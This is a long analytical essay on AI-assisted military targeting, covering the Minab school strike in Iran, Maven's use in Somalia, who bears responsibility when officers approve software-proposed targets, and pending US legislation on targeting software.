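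It is uncertain whether a larger civilian-protection staff would have caught the mistake. Ten people could not have carefully examined more than 1,000 targets in a day. But the base had been in American databases for years and the school was in a fixed location, so they could have checked the site long before the war. They might also have had relevant experience. A former adviser in the dismantled programme told ProPublica that his supervisor had selected targets for strike teams and investigated war crimes for the United Nations.

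An officer who took the record at face value could have expected almost no civilian deaths from a missile aimed at the school building. The estimate would have been very different if he had allowed for a small chance that the record was wrong. If there was one chance in 20 that the building now held 200 civilians, then:

expected civilian deaths = 0.05 × 200 = 10

Either none of them or a great many would have died, but an estimate of ten deaths would have given someone a reason to look at a recent photograph. Few kinds of verification are easier than checking a fixed building in images that are already available. The United States and Israel also chose the day the war began, so they had more control over their deadline than an army under attack would have.

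### The disputed part of AI

Early reports disagreed about whether software had put the school on the target list. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, a preliminary assessment by Central Command found that the school had been on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. The article also reports that officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and called the strike "human error in wartime". The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed human error.

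Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies people have missed.

These accounts can be reconciled. The mistake began when a person failed to update a record, but Maven may still have carried that record into the list of approved targets. Orenstein worries that the software could have given the old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence". Semafor's military experts point out that a human reviewer with the same outdated information would also have had little reason to doubt it without comparing new satellite images with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone requested that comparison.

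The best-supported criticism is that commanders set a pace that left little time for checking, and that some staff relied on Maven for a check it did not perform. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, similarly argues that the problem was a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, not the presence of AI. Software that compared old and new images, or connected the analyst's note to the target record, might have saved the school, and Palantir's new function seems to address part of that gap.

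### Mistake, violation or crime

Writing about Minab, Orenstein says that an attack on a building that is in fact a school violates the principle of distinction on its face. The United States holds that a good-faith belief about the target satisfies the duty, but only if the belief is reasonable. He thinks the failure to verify the target was a separate violation of the duty to take precautions, whatever the officers believed.

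Targeting officers may also have breached the duty of constant care if they knew the result of the first impact and continued with the later missiles, or if nobody could reassess the attack between missiles. The public evidence doesn't establish either condition.

Orenstein thinks a war crimes prosecution is unlikely. The Rome Statute covers "intentionally" directing attacks against civilian objects, and nobody in the chain of command appears to have known that the building was a school. American military law has a lower threshold. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a service member who knew, or should have known, of a duty and negligently failed to perform it can face a court martial.

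The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the violation was so obvious, and its result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to deny that the people choosing targets either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one.

If a danger was obvious, that is some evidence that a person knew of it, but people overlook obvious things, especially when working through 1,000 targets. CNN's account would make the Asser Institute's argument much stronger, because someone who went ahead after repeated warnings that the intelligence was old accepted a risk. That person still might not have intended to attack civilians, as the Rome Statute requires, but in the Galić case the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that recklessness could be enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians. Whether this was carelessness or recklessness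 depends on who received the warnings, and only the unreleased review is likely to show who did.

Boothby (2026) writes in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that the inquiry may find that Iranian authorities broke their own duty to protect civilians, since the school stood beside a likely target. Such a finding would not relieve the United States of its duty to verify what it was hitting. Human Rights Watch (2026) said the findings show a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Lawyers were still examining the available evidence in November, when Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) considered whether the strike was a violation in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*.

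Double effect does little to help us judge the officers at Central Command, because on the reported facts they neither aimed at the children nor foresaw their deaths, and so would easily meet its conditions about intention. The test of due care is what the officers did to find out whether children were at risk, and what time or targets their superiors had given up so that someone could check.

### Maven in Somalia

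Palantir now promotes its software partly as a way to protect civilians. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) connects this emphasis to the company's position in a divided Washington. Palantir's claim is plausible, because software that finds information faster could give people more time to check it or help them notice a family they would have missed. But a military could also use all the time saved to attack more targets.

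Somalia offers an early test. The US military introduced Maven there in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Developers had first trained its software on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before that date with those for the two years after, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The last row follows from the two above it:

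| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Share of strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

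The rise in the share of harmful strikes could be chance, since it is based on about nine harmful strikes before Maven and a little over 30 afterwards. If the real risk per strike had stayed the same, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about a quarter of the time.

Any of several other changes could have raised the death toll without Maven. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The new rules were looser, lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. The Intercept (2025) reported that attacks in Somalia tripled after Trump relaxed the rules.

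Shabibi accepts that these factors contributed, and notes that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so researchers cannot compare strikes with and without it. The figures therefore do not show that Maven caused the additional deaths. They do count against the claim that it made American strikes safer, because a large improvement should have lowered the rate of harm, and the rate stayed the same or rose. Maven could still have prevented deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused, but nobody has produced evidence of this.

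The early software was also poor at its basic task of detecting objects. Manson reports that the first models were less than 30 per cent accurate in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent, though these figures may not apply to Somalia. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Current versions are probably better, but the events in question date from 2018 and 2019.

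The Pentagon's own casualty figures could hardly show an improvement, because they include so few deaths to begin with. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions there since 2007 have killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while the US military has confirmed five. Airwars' figures have weaknesses too, since they depend on local reports from places that are hard to reach. The minimum of 104 deaths in the four-year comparison also exceeds the low end of Airwars' earlier estimate for the whole campaign, so the two counts seem to be based on different standards of evidence.

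It can be difficult to find out whether AI was used in even a single strike. After an attack in Iraq on 2 February 2024 killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, an American military spokesperson told Airwars that there was no indication anyone had used AI in the targeting. Another American official had said that Maven was used to find targets for the strikes that day.

More accurate detection would not necessarily have helped in one case where Maven's role is known. In October 2019, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a farm worker in the vehicle, told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost his right arm. Maven had correctly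 detected a vehicle, but that did not establish who was inside. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and has never released the results of a second review it opened after NPR investigated.

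## Who makes the judgment when a person approves a machine's proposal

Double effect and proportionality both require a person who aims at something and weighs the expected harm against it. When software proposes a target and an officer approves it, several people share that work, and possibly none of them weighs the harm.

Suppose software rates the man in the family's house as a likely fighter and signals at night that he has come home. A model based on phone data predicts that five other people are inside, and the casualty limit is ten. An officer checks that the voice on the man's phone is male, sees that the prediction is below the limit, and approves the strike 20 seconds after the name appeared. The man is the easily replaced lookout, for whom a careful commander would accept at most one civilian death.

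### What an approval has to involve

Approving someone else's proposal can be a real decision. A judge who signs a search warrant has not investigated the crime, but she reads the grounds, can question the police officer who applied, and sometimes refuses. Commanders have long relied on their staff in a similar way. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute says that conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise. Software may consider the same factors, but he thinks it is almost impossible to understand how it reaches a decision.

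Devitt holds that people are to blame for an act only if they know the situation, are able to intervene and control their own decision. Much the same conditions decide whether the officer's approval was a judgment:

| What the officer needs | What he had | What would have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A rating and a male voice | The evidence that the man is a fighter, and what he does |
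| Power to refuse | Formal power, but a commander who wants more strikes | A refusal that does him no harm and that someone records |
| Time | 20 seconds | Long enough to read the file and question an analyst |
| The estimate's limits | The number five | The age of the data, and how many people there might really be |

An officer needs to know much less to aim at a man than to weigh the other deaths the strike would cause. An officer who knows only that a name is on a list can still intend to kill the man who bears it, just as a sniper can intend to shoot the third man in a column. The officer here aims at the lookout and foresees five other deaths, but he cannot weigh those deaths because he does not know what killing the man would achieve.

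An army can add reviewers when a campaign speeds up, though pace is often given as the reason why careful approval is impossible. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move too fast for humans to check, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that Airwars counted 17,000 American and Israeli targets in Iran over 40 days, or 425 a day, a pace that Airwars called nearly unprecedented. At an hour per target, about 53 officers working eight-hour shifts could have reviewed them all. The first day, with more than 1,000 targets, would have needed about 125. A small army would struggle to find that many people with the right training and authority, but the United States would not.

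### The people who set the numbers

On one view, the judgment has moved to whoever set the casualty limit and the rating cut-off. The best argument for this is that the outcome depended more on those settings than on which officer was on duty. Another officer would have seen the same two numbers, and the strike would probably have gone ahead. If the leadership had set the limit at four, the request would have gone to a senior officer. If staff had set the cut-off above the man's rating, nobody would have considered him.

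But the people who set those numbers had never heard of the lookout. They could judge only what killing a typical junior fighter might be worth, which was a poor guide to this strike.

Different people may also have set the two numbers, and the combination can be one that nobody chose. If C is again the expected number of bystander deaths and q the chance that the target is a civilian, then:

civilian deaths per fighter killed = (C + q) ÷ (1 − q)

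Suppose the leadership decides to accept up to 20 bystander deaths to kill one fighter, assuming that the men on the target list are nearly always fighters. Elsewhere, staff who are short of targets lower the cut-off for the list, and only six in ten of the men they add are fighters. If each strike on these men kills its target and 20 bystanders, the average strike kills 0.6 fighters and 20.4 civilians, including the men wrongly listed. That is 34 civilians for each fighter. The leadership accepted 20 and the staff may never have thought about civilian deaths, so nobody decided that 34 was acceptable.

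### When nobody does the weighing

The second view is that the judgment has disappeared:

1. To judge proportionality, someone must compare the harm expected from this strike with the advantage expected from it.
2. The leaders who set the limit knew neither, because they did not have this house in mind.
3. The officer had an estimate of the harm, but did not know what the man did.
4. The software produced a rating and an estimate, and neither measures the advantage.
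5. So nobody made the comparison.

This describes the strike on the lookout accurately. Nobody overestimated his importance, because nobody asked about it.

The argument does not cover every unit. Some Israeli units confirmed a target only after hearing the man talk about his role, so their officers knew something about the military advantage of killing him. The military says that all its officers assess both the military advantage and the expected civilian harm for each target. A group can also weigh things that no member weighs alone. One analyst may know the man's role and another the building, and a legal adviser may ask whether the strike is worth it. But they have to combine what they know, and the 20-second procedure included no step for that.

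People were still responsible even where nobody made a judgment. We blame a driver who shuts his eyes, even though he makes no judgment about the pedestrian in front of him. The leaders chose a procedure in which nobody had to weigh anything, when they could have required the officer to ask what the man did. The officer could also have asked without being required to.

### Whether explicit assumptions improve the judgment

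The third view is that software improves the judgment by making people write down what they assume. A commander who approves a strike by instinct leaves little for anyone to examine, and surveys of experts suggest that another commander's instinct might be very different. Software can record the target's rating and the calls behind it, the age of the phone data, the estimate of civilian deaths, the limit on them, and the 20 seconds taken to approve the strike. A reviewer could see within minutes that nobody had asked about the target's role. The army could then require an entry for it in every later strike, which would be quicker than correcting the instincts of hundreds of officers.

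Such a record helps only if someone enters the military advantage in it and someone reads it. The Israeli military rarely even counted the dead after a strike. During the Iran war, senior members of the US House Armed Services Committee said they had no clear picture of how the military was using AI. The committee's chair, Mike Rogers, said, "My plate is full already, I'm not looking for detail like that," according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*.

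For the reported strikes on junior fighters, the second view seems right about the weighing, and the first seems right about who is most to blame. The third describes a way an army could use the same software, but no military has publicly shown that it does so.

### Whether software or its designers can intend

Some software may be coming closer to making the judgment. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that the Pentagon is reportedly using AI in Iran to recommend targets, rank them and "even evaluate whether the targeting is legal". The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said people make the final decisions to strike. Experts cited by ABC 17 News say armies should never let machines decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable.

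A program like Lavender rates how closely a man resembles known militants. It contains no plan in which anyone dies, so there is nothing in it to assess under double effect. A language model that plans strikes is a harder case because it can produce a series of steps and give reasons for them. Whether it therefore intends the result depends on what an intention is, which is disputed. But an officer can examine what part the civilian deaths play in the plan without settling that dispute.

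Suppose a program uses data from earlier strikes to rank fighters' homes by how much enemy radio traffic is likely to fall if they are hit. Traffic fell most when relatives died, because the survivors were grieving, so the program ranks a house where a fighter lives with his family above a flat where a similar fighter lives alone. The officer sees only a fighter, an address and a high rank. He aims only at the fighter, but the family's expected deaths put their house at the top of his list. If he approves the strike without knowing this, he carries out a plan that, like a terror bomber's, works partly through civilian deaths.

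To test whether a program treats the deaths of relatives as a benefit, engineers could run it again with the family removed from its data and see whether the house drops down the list. Bennett asked much the same question about his two pilots, but a pilot can only report what he thinks he would have done. There is no public evidence that any military ranks homes this way.

Designers have intentions, but their software passes on only the effects of their choices. Lavender's developers reportedly included employees of a Hamas-run ministry among the militants in its training data. A developer who did this because he wanted civilian officials dead intended to harm civilians, while one who did it because their records were easy to get was careless. The software would have produced the same list in both cases, so we would need evidence about the developer to know which it was.

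Neglect is probably much more common than malice. Devitt warns that if engineers spend most of their time teaching software to classify military targets and little on protected objects, the software will be worse at recognizing what an army must not hit. An article on Just Security argues that developers of military AI have defaulted to pursuing lethality and a narrow idea of effectiveness, and that functions that could protect civilians are underfunded. A developer who knows this foresees unnecessary civilian deaths, even if he never learns where they happen.

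### Whom the law holds responsible

Article 57 of the Protocol places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The officer who approves the strike clearly decides upon it. A leader who authorizes officers to bomb the homes of junior fighters at night, and to accept up to 20 civilian deaths each time, arguably helps to plan those attacks. An engineer who trained the software a year earlier probably does not. Switzerland ratified the Protocol with a reservation that these duties bound only officers at battalion level and above, but later withdrew it.

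Human Rights Watch points out that the law presupposes a decision-maker with the training, information, time and procedures to exercise judgment. An army that denies an officer these things makes it very hard for him to comply with the law.

In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. In the test strike, such a person would have opened the lookout's file, so the officer cannot defend himself by saying that he looked for only 20 seconds. If the evidence was on a network he could not access, it was not available to him, and whoever designed the procedure is at fault.

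The tribunal asks what a reasonable person would have expected, so an officer can pass the test without having weighed civilian deaths against military advantage. If the man had been a battalion commander, the same careless approval might have led to a proportionate strike, even with five deaths. The officer could still have broken the separate duty to verify his target.

The Rome Statute requires more for a conviction, because the attacker must know that the harm would be "clearly excessive". The Elements of Crimes, which the International Criminal Court uses to interpret the statute, adds in a footnote that the perpetrator must have made this value judgment himself. An officer who thought that five civilian deaths were far too many for killing a lookout and went ahead could therefore be guilty, if judges agreed that the excess was clear. An officer who never compared the deaths with the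 military gain has a good defence, although judges might infer what he thought from what he knew. The rule makes sense for one commander who orders one attack, but in a headquarters where nobody has to make that comparison, it protects the officers who don't make it. The statute also lists this crime only for international armed conflicts, so it does not cover a war between a state and an armed group unless that war also counts as international.

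A commander can be guilty of his forces' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to act. But this requires that someone committed a crime, and if no officer had the required knowledge, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent. A commander can also commit a crime through someone who is not guilty of it, but prosecutors would have to prove that he knew the attacks would be clearly excessive, and he may have known only how many deaths to expect in total.

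| Person | Choice | Why it is hard to hold him responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Approving officer | Approved the strike | He followed the procedure and did not know that the man was a lookout |
| Leader who set the limit | Allowed ten deaths per strike | He never considered this house |
| Staff who set the cut-off | Marked the man as a suspect | They ordered no strike and may not have known the limit |
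| Developer | Decided who counted as a militant in the training data | He did his work before the attack and did not choose how officers would use it |

The officer is the easiest person to blame because his name is on the approval. Devitt says that operators risk becoming "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, while those who create and deploy the systems face little accountability. In her account, a badly informed person is not to blame unless he kept himself uninformed. By that standard, an officer who could have opened the file but did not bother is to blame. If his commander told him not to waste time on files, he has a much better excuse, and the commander is more to blame.

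The state remains responsible for an unlawful strike even if no individual is guilty. To hold the state responsible, a victim's family has to find out how the decision was made, and opaque software and classified operations make this harder, according to Just Security.

### Whether American policy covers targeting software

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous functions. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A program that proposes names for an officer to approve does not meet this definition, even if the officer spends 20 seconds on each name and never rejects one.

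On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the new version should treat software that selects targets and directs weapons as a weapon system. This would close one gap, but CSIS keeps the condition that the software acts "without further intervention by a human operator". Lavender would still fall outside the definition because a person signs off on its proposals.

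Section 1524 of the House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence policy bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, including systems used to develop targets and choose weapons. Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". The section would bring Maven under the directive, but the protection would depend on the rules the Pentagon then wrote.

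Senators have also taken up this problem. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee approved Senator Mark Kelly's amendment to write the 2023 directive into law, and voted 18 to nine to send its defence bill to the full Senate. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary on 12 June to ask, among other things, how the updated directive would guard against the risks of relying on targeting recommendations from software.

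### What the proposed remedies would restore

Section 1647 of the Senate bill applies to autonomous weapons and to AI used in targeting. It would require systems that let commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", meaning that they can supervise and stop the force, ensure that it is legal, and understand the context. It would also require training in how to question and override the software. These requirements would strengthen the power to refuse, but the officer in the test strike could already have stopped the attack. He had no reason to because nobody had told him about the lookout.

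Other bills would address different parts of the problem, as Just Security describes them:

- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain or anomalous outputs for further human review. This could help with estimates based on old phone data, if the software flagged them as uncertain.
- Senator Adam Schiff's would require operators to assess whether outputs comply with the law, which comes closest to requiring someone to weigh. It would also require testing with realistic numbers of civilians present.
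- Kelly's would require the military to keep records of targeting decisions, though it gives little guidance on what they must contain.

Schiff's bill would also name a commander accountable for each engagement "or class of engagements". This would write the first view into law, since a commander who sets a limit for a class of strikes would have to answer for all of them. It might also lead the approving officer to think that the weighing was someone else's job.

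None of the bills deals with the speed and scale of operations, and none systematically requires the military to assess how a system would affect civilians before using it. Just Security expected Congress to settle on a compromise text in December 2026 or January 2027.

Human Rights Watch asked states in June 2026 for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". It would last until states could ensure, among other things, that the systems' speed and scale stay within what their users can mentally handle, that no life-and-death decision is automated in practice, and that people can explain and trace what the systems do. These conditions cover the time people have to judge and the grounds they judge on, and they apply to an army's practice, so a formal approval would not satisfy them. The moratorium might deprive an army of some help it needs, but its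 wording probably allows a program that warns that a target record is out of date, because a program that checks a target an analyst has chosen is not the basis for choosing it. Such a warning could prevent a strike on the wrong building if commanders heed it.

Suppliers have also tried to set limits. In February 2026 Anthropic objected when the Pentagon rejected its proposed contract safeguards, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, treat the dispute as one over who decides the legal, ethical and safety limits of such systems. A contract can rule out certain uses, but a supplier has no way to judge whether a particular strike is proportionate.

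Outside review would need better records. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, calls for records of what operators, commanders and legal advisers decided, in a form that independent reviewers can use. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn's *Questions for Congress* (2 November 2026) proposes questions for members of Congress to ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

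The share of the software's proposals that officers reject would be good evidence of whether approvals involve any judgment, and the military could release that figure without revealing any targets. If one in ten proposed names is wrong and officers reject one in 200, they catch at most one mistake in 20.
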